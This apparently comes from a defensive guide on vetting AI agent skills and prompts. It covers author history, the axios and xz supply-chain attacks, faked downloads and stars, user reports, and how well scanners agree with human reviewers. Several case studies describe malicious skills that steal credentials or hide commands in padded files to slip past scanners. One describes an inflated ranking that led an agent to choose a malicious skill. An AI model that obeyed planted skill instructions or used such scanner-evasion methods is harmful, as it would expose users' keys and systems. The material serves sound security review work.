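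A free skill earns its author no fees, so it gives them little financial reason to stay honest, while each new user who installs it increases what they could steal. In the July 2026 campaign of cloned skills that later turned malicious, the attackers collected SSH keys (which give access to remote computers), cloud credentials and package-manager tokens, according to Li and colleagues. The table lists having something to lose first because the author's reason to stay honest has to come from outside the free skill, such as a job, paying customers or another project that matters to them.

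### What account age shows

When the ClawHavoc campaign reached ClawHub in early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there. An attacker could meet that requirement by opening accounts a week ahead. The campaign eventually included at least 1,184 skills, according to a count that Li and colleagues cite. Honest beginners met the same requirement, so users could not rely on it to tell them from attackers before the skills did harm.

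The minimum GitHub account age later rose to 14 days, according to an error message listed, as of April 2026, in a publishing guide that a user posted on ClawHub. ClawHub may have changed the figure again since then. The registry relies heavily on action after publication. ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes it as "open to publishing" and lists user reports, moderation holds and hidden listings among its safeguards.

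A longer minimum account age would slow down attackers who had not prepared, but it would also keep out honest newcomers for longer. Account age helps a reviewer only if it differs between attackers and honest authors. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of malicious skills and 20% of harmless ones come from accounts less than three months old. A young account would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. In a quiet period, with 3 malicious skills in 1,000, it would raise the chance of malice from 0.3% to 0.9%. During a campaign, with one skill in ten malicious, the chance would rise from 10% to 25%. Even with a link this strong, most skills from new accounts would be harmless in both cases.

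An account's activity is more informative than its age. An account opened in 2016 but inactive until last month effectively has a one-month record. Years of work count for more when other people reviewed, used or argued about it at the time, because that evidence is in accounts the author does not control.

### A stolen account: axios

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Few npm authors could show a stronger track record than its maintainers. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which installed remote-control software on users' computers. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

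*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length the maintainer's account of how the attack happened. About two weeks earlier, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with staff profiles. During a later video meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The "update" was malware that gave the attacker access to the npm account, even though the maintainer had two-factor login switched on.

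Nothing in the maintainer's history could have warned users, because the history was genuine and the person publishing was somebody else. The warning signs were in the release. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, compared the npm records for version 1.14.1 with those for the version before it:

- An automated GitHub workflow had published 1.14.0, but 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's personal account.
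- The maintainer's email address had changed from a Gmail address to a Proton Mail one.
- The new version added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, a name close to that of the genuine package crypto-js, although no axios code used it.

The attacker had first published plain-crypto-js less than 19 hours before the malicious axios release. Each of these facts could be innocent, since people change email providers and sometimes publish by hand, but together they gave a careful user good reason to stop and ask.

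The change in publishing method would have been less useful as a warning about the other malicious version, which was in the older 0.x line. The maintainer still published that line with a long-lived access token, so a release outside the automated workflow would not have stood out.

A user who checked the project's own page for complaints might also have been misled, because the attacker used the maintainer's stolen GitHub account to delete warnings that community members had filed within the first hour or so. A second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, noticed the deletions and publicised them, but had fewer permissions than the stolen account and could not revoke its access. DigitalBrainJS contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions about three hours after the first appeared, so anyone who waited even a day before installing new versions would have avoided them.

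A reviewer can likewise check whether a skill's account, contact details, publishing method and file list match those of earlier versions. If a thief takes over the account behind a plain prompt, the danger is mainly to applications that fetch the latest text by name, because saved copies don't change.

### A patient contributor: xz

In the other kind of failure, the attacker builds a reputation instead of stealing an account, and then exploits that reputation. The best-documented case is the attack on xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs it from public messages and code changes.

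Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first change to the xz project in October 2021 and followed it with useful work. In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain that the project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. They kept pressing him to hand over control.

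By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly and received the project's bug reports along with Collin. Jia Tan built a release for the first time in March 2023 and took over the website in January 2024. In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in.

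A developer, Andres Freund, found the xz backdoor largely because he noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that part of the malicious code was only in the downloadable release, not in the public repository. The rest was in compressed files that looked like test data, though no test in that version used them.

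Checking Jia Tan's record would not have revealed the plan. The early contributions look harmless even in hindsight, and other people had accepted them. A checker in 2023 would have found the endorsement of a respected maintainer and two years of steady, real work, which met the "years of work" standard in the table.

Other signs were visible. Kumar and Ens seemed to exist only on the xz mailing list, and journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere, even in data breaches. One contributor had gradually gained control of the code, releases, bug reports and website. In March 2024 another apparent stranger, who had contributed groundwork for the backdoor the previous summer, returned to urge the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the new version. These signs were weak because small projects often have pseudonymous helpers and overworked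 maintainers are usually glad to share the work.

Comparing the release with the repository could have provided stronger evidence. But xz releases routinely contained generated files that were not in the repository, so the checker would have had to notice that one familiar-looking build script differed from its usual version. The same comparison is much easier with a skill, which often has only a handful of files.

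Attackers would rarely find it worthwhile to spend two years building a track record to deceive the users of a single skill, since they can easily publish hundreds of copies under new names. The danger is greater when a large company uses a skill that has access to its servers. An author's long record is a good reason for such a company to consider a prompt, but not to skip reading it.

### Assessing two invented authors

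Joan Tull opened her GitHub account five weeks ago and has published one skill, which turns rough notes into meeting minutes. No other project uses her work, nobody has reported a security problem, and her profile gives only a name and a town. The reviewer has no reason to trust her or to suspect her in particular, so the estimated chance that her skill is malicious starts at the base rate of a few in a thousand.

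Because Joan has no track record, a colleague reads all 70 lines of her skill, including the raw text, and finds no scripts or outside addresses. The organisation then runs the skill without network access or passwords, which it doesn't need for writing minutes. These precautions take perhaps half an hour. If the skill had required access to the company's email, reading it and finding no problems would not have been enough, and the reviewer would have looked for an alternative from an author with a reputation to protect.

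Henrik Sall has maintained a spreadsheet library for nine years. Several large projects depend on it, and he fixed both of its reported vulnerabilities within two weeks. The organisation has used his skill for formatting financial reports since the spring. A new version appeared yesterday. Sall normally publishes through an automated workflow, but this version came from a personal login. His contact address is new, and the skill now tells the agent to install a package first published two days ago. A user asked about the package on the project page, and the question has since disappeared.

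The reviewer keeps using the old version and blocks the new one. They write to Sall at the address in last year's library documentation and to his employer, but not to the new address, which may belong to a thief. If Sall confirms that he made the release and explains the package, his record counts in his favour again, though somebody should still read the package before the agent installs it. If nobody replies, the reviewer can rely on his nine years of good work only for the versions he published before the change.

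## Reading downloads, stars, comments and user reports

Many authors have no track record to examine, but a registry page usually shows how other people have responded to the prompt. Most of the figures on the page count actions, such as downloading or starring, that don't require reading the prompt.

| Signal | What adds one to the count | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A person or program fetches the files | Whether anyone opened, ran or kept them |
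| Star | A signed-in account clicks a button | Why, and whether its owner looked at the files |
| Copy in another repository | Somebody adds the files to a project | Whether they chose this prompt or took a whole collection |
| Comment | An account posts some text | Whether the writer used the prompt, and which version |
| User report | An account alleges a problem | Whether the allegation is true |

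Some people star a GitHub repository to show approval to their followers, while others use stars as bookmarks, according to *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). A star can therefore mean that somebody plans to look at the files later. A star applies to the whole repository, which may hold hundreds of prompts, and it remains when the owner rewrites them.

Counts from different registries are not comparable. The registry skillsmp.com shows stars and ClawHub shows downloads. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skill listings on the two sites, therefore treats popularity on each as a separate variable.

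### What false downloads achieved on ClawHub

In late January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawHub, then named ClawdHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, but anyone who used it saw the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

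O'Reilly told The Stack that the download counter had no rate limit and did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. A script repeating one request raised the count above 4,000. By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries downloaded the skill within eight hours. The test had no comparison skill with an uninflated count, so it is unknown how many of the 16 would have downloaded it without the inflated count.

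O'Reilly later replaced the skill with a version that runs no commands. A separate directory, ClawKit, lists this version (*What Would Elon Do?* by orlyjamie) as "Official Verified" with 1,287 stars. The stars probably belong to the shared repository that holds it. The same page includes O'Reilly's warning that download counts and stars "can be faked".

By March ClawHub had better defences. It limited how quickly one user or internet address could send requests, and it ignored repeat downloads of the same skill within an hour. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company's researchers got around both measures. In the registry's public source code, they found an internal function that raised the download counter without any checks and that the developers had left open to anyone on the internet.

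Silverfort researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. Its script sent the username and the computer's network name to a Silverfort server, and the registry did not flag the skill as malicious. The researchers then sent more than 20,000 fake download requests. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category, and over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

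The 3,900 figure counts executions, and one agent can run a skill many times, so the number of people affected was probably smaller. Silverfort promotes its own plugin for screening skills, so it has an interest in the problem, but the developers fixed the flaw quickly, which supports Silverfort's account of it.

When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs and gave the high score as its reason. ClawHub's search gives each result a score, which rises with the download count. This was a single test, but any agent using the same search would have received the same inflated score. Li and colleagues list ranking manipulation as a separate threat because people and automated installers both prefer highly ranked skills. An organisation that lets agents install skills is safer giving them a list of approved ones than access to a public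 search.

A listing's position may matter more than its star or download count. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* reports an experiment that added stars to GitHub repositories, though too few to make them trend, and its subtitle calls the result a "(Non)-Impact" on software downloads. Silverfort's false downloads, by contrast, put a skill at the top of the search results. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle whether position matters more.

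Real attackers' skills have also shown high download counts. On 2 February 2026, a researcher at Snyk found a malicious skill named "clawhub" with 7,743 downloads. Nobody has established how many of those were genuine. Users would have learned more from opening the file than from the count. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports that many of the malicious instructions in the same campaign were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md.

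### Downloads that no person made

A download count can rise even if nobody fakes a request. When an author publishes a new version of a package on npm, security scanners, analysis bots and mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry) download it automatically. npm includes most of this traffic in its download figures.

The security company Tenable found attackers exploiting this with a package called ambar-src. According to Tenable's *Download pumping*, the attackers published 428 harmless versions in two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they added a malicious version. They eventually published 724 versions, and downloads reached about 50,000. The long release history also made the package look well maintained.

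That is about 70 downloads per version. In Tenable's tests with three packages, each new version drew 136 to 158 downloads on average, so automatic traffic could account for all of ambar-src's downloads. The highest average went to a package whose installation script changed with every release. Tenable had expected this, because malware often runs from such scripts and scanners examine them. Security scanners can therefore inflate the download counts of the packages they inspect most.

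ClawHub's figures may contain similar traffic. Data in Xiong and Zhang's study of the registry, *After the Party* (2026), imply that the less-downloaded half of its skills averaged about 360 downloads each in June 2026, although most skills had no stars or comments. Xiong and Zhang did not investigate who or what downloaded them. A reviewer who sees a high count on a new prompt can at least check the number of releases. If there are hundreds from the first few days, the count means very little.

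### Six million suspected fake stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, and some users trade them with one another. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) investigates how common this is by searching the records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

Researchers looked for accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else. They also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts that acted together on ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within the same 30 days. The two searches found about six million suspected fake stars.

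Many popular projects had a few of these stars without having bought any, probably because fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that met two conditions:

- In at least one month, the repository gained more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these made up over half of that month's total.
- Suspected fake stars made up more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received.

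This left 18,617 repositories. Public data cannot prove that a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested their method indirectly. By January 2025, 90.42% of these repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The method also detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were disguised malware. Among the repositories still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing. Campaigns of this kind peaked in July 2024, when they involved 16.66% of repositories that received 50 or more stars that month.

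Stars can be faked, so a hundred of them is weak evidence that a project has real users. One repository in the study had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency.

Fake stars attracted little lasting attention. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months the association became slightly negative. This may discourage start-ups that want a lasting audience, but it is unlikely to deter malware authors, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

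He and colleagues advise against relying on star counts alone for high-stakes decisions. Their findings apply directly to plain prompts published in GitHub collections, because stars on those collections work the same way.

Anyone who wants to look behind a star count can start with the accounts. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flags a star as anomalous if at least two of these signs are present:

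- The account was no more than seven days old when it gave the star.
- The name, biography, location, email and website fields in its profile are all blank.
- The star arrived during an unusual burst.

A burst of stars can have an innocent cause. The agent project AutoGPT had one while its demonstration was popular. An unusual pattern is a reason to ignore the stars, but it doesn't prove that the project's owner bought them.

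### Most skills have no feedback at all

Most skills on ClawHub have no stars or comments for a reviewer to consult. Xiong and Zhang recorded all 65,175 skills listed on 22 June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither, while only 1.72% had a comment.

A lack of feedback is therefore a weak warning sign. Most harmless skills have no stars or comments, so even if every malicious skill lacked them too, malicious skills would lack them only about 1.3 times as often as harmless ones (100 ÷ 77.86).

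The researchers searched the skills' text for twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands or using passwords. Among skills with readable text and no stars or comments, 84.34% matched at least one kind. A match means that the text contains certain words or settings, which doesn't prove the skill is dangerous. Skills with comments matched slightly more kinds on average (2.92 against 2.32), so the lack of feedback was not concentrated among the most powerful skills.

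Users may be unable to read comments even where they exist. ClawHub displayed comments in March, but by June its pages showed only the number of comments, so users couldn't tell whether they were thanks or warnings. In a June copy of its moderation rules, ClawHub invited users to report "scam comments", which suggests that some people had misused the feature. The November copy does not mention comments.

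Xiong and Zhang also tested whether simple features could predict which skills would remain listed. They used counts of downloads, stars, files, scripts and versions, along with whether a skill had any scripts or more than one version. On 14 July, 97.54% of the June listings were still there.

No feature consistently predicted whether a skill would remain. Skills with more downloads were less likely to remain in a partial sample from March, but more likely to remain in the full June set. After the researchers adjusted for age, the June result reversed, and skills with more downloads or any stars were less likely to remain. Among the 31,031 skills created by the March cutoff, none of the seven features was positively associated with remaining. In that group, downloads one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale were associated with 53% lower odds of remaining.

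Even a stable predictor would not have shown which skills were safe, because an owner can withdraw a harmless skill and a malicious one can remain until somebody notices it. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced automated screening, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

### Which repositories people copy from

Developers often copy skills from one GitHub repository to another without using a registry. A copy might seem a better sign of trust than a star, since someone has at least added the skill to a project. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructs how skills spread this way during the format's first ten months.

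The study covers about 2.2 million adoptions. An adoption is the first appearance of a skill in a given repository, and Seddik dated each one from the history of the skill's SKILL.md file. One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

The file history doesn't record where a copy came from, so Seddik inferred it. If one commit added at least ten skills, and a single earlier repository already held at least half of them, Seddik treated that repository as the source. For 1,534 skill folders, an installer had recorded the true source and date. The inferred date was within seven days of the recorded date in 94.6% of these cases, but the inferred source was correct in only 26.7%. The method usually picked a large catalogue that held many of the same skills, so its results describe who distributes skills rather than who writes them.

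A few repositories were the source of almost all copies, and star counts barely helped to find them. Ranking repositories by how often others had already copied from them identified 4.0 times as many later copies as ranking by stars. Most of the top sources without stars were ordinary projects, which a reviewer who looked only at famous repositories would have missed.

Seddik then asked which repositories a security team should check first. Seddik trained a model on copying before 1 April 2026 to predict which repositories people copy from, using each repository's age, stars, number of skills and number of past copies. Seddik used the model to choose 100 repositories, assumed that auditors would remove every high-risk skill from them, and calculated how many later adoptions this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

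Auditing the 100 repositories that the model ranked highest prevented 14.9% of later high-risk adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most starred. The model's list also did better when Seddik moved the dividing date to 1 March or 1 May. Even a list chosen with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the later high-risk adoptions involved new skills.

In this study, "high-risk" means that a skill includes executable files, approves tool use in advance or instructs the agent to take risky actions. Many useful skills do these things, so 14.9% is not the share of attacks that an audit would stop. Real auditors would also miss some skills and could not delete others from repositories they don't control. The comparison with stars is more reliable than either percentage because the same assumptions apply to both lists.

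A large number of copies is weaker evidence for a single skill than it appears. People copied whole catalogues far more often than individual skills, so the owner of a copy may never have opened that skill's file. Only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit at their source, so an author's security fix usually doesn't reach them.

The study is more useful to an organisation with limited time for reviews, which can list the repositories its staff copy from most often and read those first, however few stars they have. A new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in the first week, so an early review can still prevent most of the spread. Seddik studied only SKILL.md files, but the same approach makes sense for a collection of plain prompts that many employees use.

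### What a useful review contains

A review is useful when other people can check it, so they need to know who wrote it, which exact version the reviewer examined and what the reviewer found.

Unit 42's report on a malicious skill for users of the trading site TradingView gives the file's SHA-256 hash and its publication date, 17 May 2026. Anyone with a copy can compute its hash and check whether the findings apply to it. Snyk's report on the fake "clawhub" skill names the researcher who found it, Luca Beurer-Kellner, and shows the hidden command in its original and decoded forms.

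Favourable reviews are rarely specific. "Works perfectly" shows at most that the main function worked for one person, and the altered PowerPoint skill could have earned the same praise. A comment such as "I read all four files in version 1.3, and the script contacts only the calendar service" is much more useful because another reader can check it in minutes.

Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's scanners often disagreed. They suggest that registries show the version, date, evidence and type of each review, so that users can tell a human inspection from an automated scan or a check of the listing's details. Until registries do this, the source repository's issue pages are a better guide than its star count. A study by He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns seldom opened issues, commented or proposed code. These contributions take more effort to fake than stars, although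 language models are probably making plausible comments easier to produce.

O'Reilly, quoted by 404 Media, advises users to read what a skill does and to check when it was last updated, who maintains it and what files it includes. This takes a few minutes for a typical skill, and less for a plain prompt.

A specific warning deserves more attention than many compliments because the reviewer can check it against the file. Searching for warnings elsewhere also helps, since whoever controls the project's account can delete complaints from the project's own pages, as the axios attacker did.

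### How user reports work and how people can abuse them

ClawHub introduced a reporting button around the time of the ClawHavoc campaign in early 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) quotes the original rules. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and the registry automatically hid any skill with more than three unique reports.

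Four accounts were therefore enough to hide a skill. The rule let users stop an obvious attack before any moderator was awake, but it also let a dishonest competitor easily hide a legitimate skill. An attacker with four accounts could have hidden the genuine version of a skill and left users with the attacker's copy.

The November 2026 version of ClawHub's rules mentions no automatic threshold. ClawHub asks for specific reports that moderators can act on, and warns that people who abuse the system may face action against their own accounts. According to the staff instructions in OpenClaw's *clawhub moderation*, a moderator can resolve a report by hiding the skill. Banning an account hides everything it owns and adds an entry to an audit log. If the ban was a mistake, an administrator can reverse it and restore the skills.

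ClawHub users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions, undeclared requests for credentials, suspicious installation instructions and impersonation. ClawHub does not accept reports about ordinary vulnerabilities in a skill's code and directs users to the publisher instead. A skill with a known security flaw can therefore have no reports against it on ClawHub.

A reviewer who finds that ClawHub has hidden or held a skill should not install it until the owner fixes the problem or moderators restore the listing. Some holds are false alarms, but waiting usually does little harm. The lack of a hold is much weaker evidence, because somebody has to notice a problem before they can report it. The five skills identified by Unit 42 remained available until its researchers reported them. OpenClaw then deleted all five and banned the accounts.

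An employee who finds something wrong should send the registry the exact version, the relevant lines and a description of what happened. They should also save a copy, since the listing may soon disappear. For a plain prompt from a web page, the site's owner may be the only person to contact. The employee also needs to warn colleagues directly, because removing a prompt from a public site does not delete copies people have already installed or saved.

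## Using security scans and independent audits

Few skills have user comments, but in June 2026 Xiong and Zhang found an automated review status on 99.51% of listings in the ClawHub registry. The value of a label such as "Pass" depends on who or what inspected the skill, which files the inspection covered and what counted as a problem.

### Scans, verdicts, lists and audits

Unit 42 calls ClawHub's page of scan results an "audit page", although it may be that no person has looked at the skill. Four kinds of check go by similar names:

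| Kind of check | What it examines | Who or what decides | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Files and text, within the tool's limits | A program, sometimes a language model | The tool found nothing it looks for |
| Registry verdict | Scan results, plus facts about the listing and its publisher | The registry's software or staff | The registry is willing to distribute the skill |
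| Curated list | Whatever the curator chooses to check | The curator | The curator is willing to recommend the skill |
| Human audit | One exact version, which people read and sometimes run | The auditors | The auditors found nothing within their stated scope |

A registry verdict may involve very little human judgement. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub's software, ClawScan, combines the results of three scanners with information about the skill's origin and moderation history, then uses a language model to produce the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in their data. A clean scan and a clean verdict are therefore not independent, because the verdict is based partly on the scan.

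ClawHub's VirusTotal page for a skill combines antivirus results with an assessment from Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool. A reviewer who reads that "VirusTotal found nothing" should therefore find out which of the two checks the writer means.

### What an audit must state

An audit is usable if a stranger can tell what the auditor did and could repeat it. It needs to state:

- **the exact version**, with a hash of the whole folder or of every file
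- **the scope**, meaning the files the auditor covered and the question they tried to answer
- **the method**, such as reading the text, running a named scanner or executing the skill in an isolated environment
- **the date**
- **the auditor**, with enough detail to judge their experience
- **who paid**, and whether the auditor wrote the skill, sells it or sells a product that the findings would promote
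- **what the auditor left unexamined**, such as oversized files, linked web pages or packages that the skill installs

Automated records can cover the easier items well. For example, ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026) page for a skill named skill-engineer lists the skill's version (3.2.0), a file hash, the verdict "benign" and the time of the verdict (4:05 a.m. on 30 April).

It matters who pays or employs an auditor, because few people audit skills without an interest in the outcome. Koc and colleagues compare three scanners, one of which is made by NVIDIA, and four of the six researchers work there. They disclose this on the first page, so readers can allow for it. This interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the people who know a scanner best often work for its maker.

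An audit that leaves out several of these items is closer to a user's comment. It may still be a good reason to look at a particular file, especially if it reports a problem, but it can't replace the organisation's own review.

### Why three scanners rarely flag the same skill

ClawHub runs three scanners on nearly every skill, so Koc and colleagues could compare them on 67,453 skills. They counted a skill as flagged by a scanner if that scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. The last two columns of the table use the registry's final verdict.

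| Scanner | What it inspects | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, and the reputation of web addresses | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as risky commands or exposed passwords | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

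In the collection, 35,600 skills (52.8%) were flagged by at least one scanner. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468, or 0.69% of the collection, were flagged by all three. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The figure of 81.9% is due in large part to SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half the registry and accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills with a single flag. But the other two scanners, VirusTotal and static analysis, also seldom agree. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected if their flags were unrelated.

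The scanners disagree largely because they inspect different things. Antivirus engines look for known malware in files, and only about 10% of the skills in the released data include code files. SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent more access than it needs or that fail to disclose what the skill does, and a skill can have either problem without containing malware.

One of the skills in the data, scald/granola, copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login session of an app that is already open. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry rated it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the skill really does access private notes, and it openly describes doing so. Users can see from the score what they are accepting.

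The pattern is reversed among the 206 malicious skills. SkillSpector raised no issues on 192 of them, so a skill with a SkillSpector warning was less likely to receive a malicious verdict than one without. Its warnings still aren't reassuring, because the verdicts are automated and partly reflect VirusTotal's results. The pattern shows that a tool for finding excessive access can be poor at finding malware.

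Reviewers should therefore investigate the reason for each flag rather than count flags. If VirusTotal flags a skill, the reviewer should find out which file caused the flag and how the engines classified it. If SkillSpector flags a skill, the reviewer should ask whether the skill needs the access that was flagged. Email access makes sense for a skill that sends email but not for one that formats tables.

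A clean antivirus result means almost nothing for a plain prompt because there is no program to inspect. A scanner that reads instructions, such as SkillSpector, can examine the prompt's text, but SkillSpector also raised warnings on 32.7% of the skills that the registry rated clean. An organisation that uses such a tool on its prompt library should expect many warnings about harmless text.

### How often scanners agree with human reviewers

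When scanners disagree, their results alone don't show which of them is right. Xiong and Zhang investigated this by comparing human judgements with scan results from the ClawHub registry, which at the time came from a language-model scanner, a static-analysis scanner and VirusTotal.

To make sure that people and scanners had examined the same files, researchers kept only skills whose latest version matched an archive from March 2026, with the same size and hash for every file. Of 61,990 skills with results from all three scanners, 276 qualified. The researchers sampled 180 of these, including 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had.

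Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, independently labelled all 180 skills using shared written rules, without seeing the scan results. After discussing their disagreements, they objected to 69 skills and accepted 111. An objection meant that the skill raised a definite concern that deserved human review, for example about privacy or money, which is a much lower standard than finding it malicious.

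In the table, sensitivity is the share of skills the reviewers objected to that the scanner had flagged, and specificity is the share of skills they accepted that it had not flagged. Xiong and Zhang weighted both rates to represent the full pool of 276. The likelihood ratios follow from these rates.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
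|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 1.6 | 0.89 |

Suppose a reviewer initially estimates a 10% chance that a careful reader would object to a skill, and the language-model scanner then returns a clean result.

- A clean result appears on 38.94% of the skills that reviewers object to and on 81.28% of the others.
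- The likelihood ratio is 38.94 ÷ 81.28, or about 0.48.
- A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9.
- After the clean result the odds are 0.48 to 9, or about 1 to 19.

The chance of an objection has fallen from 10% to about 5%, a useful but partial reduction. A flag would have raised it to about 27%. Clean results from the other two scanners barely change the initial 10%, because VirusTotal missed about 75% of the skills that people objected to and static analysis missed about 78%.

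In this pool, three clean results together were not much more reassuring than one. The reviewers objected to 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, and the published rates imply that they objected to about 23% of those that the language-model scanner had passed. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the other two scanners, but multiplying the three ratios would have predicted an objection rate of about 18%.

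These rates describe two reviewers' objections in a pool of 276 skills, not how well the scanners detect malice across the registry. The pool also includes only skills unchanged since March, and the language-model scanner's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%. Newer models may do better. For plain prompts, the language-model result is the most relevant of the three because that scanner can assess the wording itself, but the percentages may differ.

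### omnicogg: an oversized file and 5,000 downloads

A scanner can also return a clean result because it never examined the harmful part. The ClawHub skill omnicogg was advertised as a single interface connecting an agent to Reddit, Spotify, GitHub and other services. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis for the security company JFrog, found that the skill's README file contained an installation command that would download and run a program from an outside server. The file was about 22 megabytes, nearly all of it padding, and many scanners skip files that large or read only part of them.

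ClawDex, a third-party scanner, rated omnicogg benign, and none of the 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the file. ClawHub's own scanner and VirusTotal did warn about the broad access the skill requested, but neither warning mentioned the command. A user who looked into them could reasonably have decided that a tool for connecting six services needs broad access, and installed it.

When Cohen published the analysis on 6 March 2026, omnicogg had been on ClawHub for 19 days and had more than 5,000 downloads. As with other ClawHub counts, some of these downloads may not have been made by people. In mid-May, Unit 42 found the skill still available for download and still clean on VirusTotal. Unit 42 wrote that ClawHub's own audit was in review, but Unit 42's screenshot of the page shows a pass.

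A reviewer who checked the list of files and their sizes would have seen the problem before decoding a line. An ordinary README is a few pages of text, so a 22-megabyte one is suspicious. Cohen also noticed that the skill contained no code that could perform its advertised functions, and that it included instructions for users to install a Python package that did not exist. A reviewer could find both of these problems by hand. It also matters where a reviewer looks, because a third-party site that displays skills showed only two of omnicogg's files. Cohen found the README by going to ClawHub itself.

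Reviewers should treat any file the scanner skipped as unexamined, whatever the scan's overall label. If the report doesn't list the files scanned, they can compare the skill's file sizes with the scanner's published limits, or refuse a text-based skill that contains an unexplained large file.

The scanners had weaknesses besides padding. The security company Trail of Bits got harmful test skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's and three others, and warns that attackers can keep adjusting a skill until it passes a scanner (Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026)). The likelihood ratios above come from ordinary listings, so a clean result probably deserves even less weight when an attacker has designed a skill to pass a particular scanner.

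### How to run a human audit

The test by Liu and colleagues is a good model for a human audit because two researchers independently judged each suspicious case and had a record of what the skill did when it ran.

The review process in *Beyond Maliciousness* had some useful safeguards. Reviewers could not see one another's conclusions, and each recorded the files they had read, their verdict and the lines that decided it. A lead reviewer then checked every claim of a missed threat against the original files and rejected two plausible accusations. In one, the supposed device fingerprint was a random number that the skill generated on the user's computer.

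An organisation can combine these practices:

1. Write down what counts as a problem before anyone opens the skill.
2. Give two people the same exact version, and withhold the scan results until they have finished.
3. Have each of them list every file they read and the lines behind their verdict.
4. Run the skill in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and record what it does.
5. Have a third person check the cited lines where the two disagree or where either reports a serious problem.
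6. Keep the original judgements as well as the final one.

Withholding the scan results from the two reviewers prevents a passing result from making them less careful. Their original judgements are worth keeping because they show how often the reviewers disagree. If they disagree often, the written definition of a problem probably needs revision.

Reviewers should read the raw files, because a formatted page can hide instructions. Running the skill can reveal some problems that reading misses. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate way to assess risk, but too expensive to apply to a whole registry. A short test can still miss harmful behavior that isn't triggered while the test runs.

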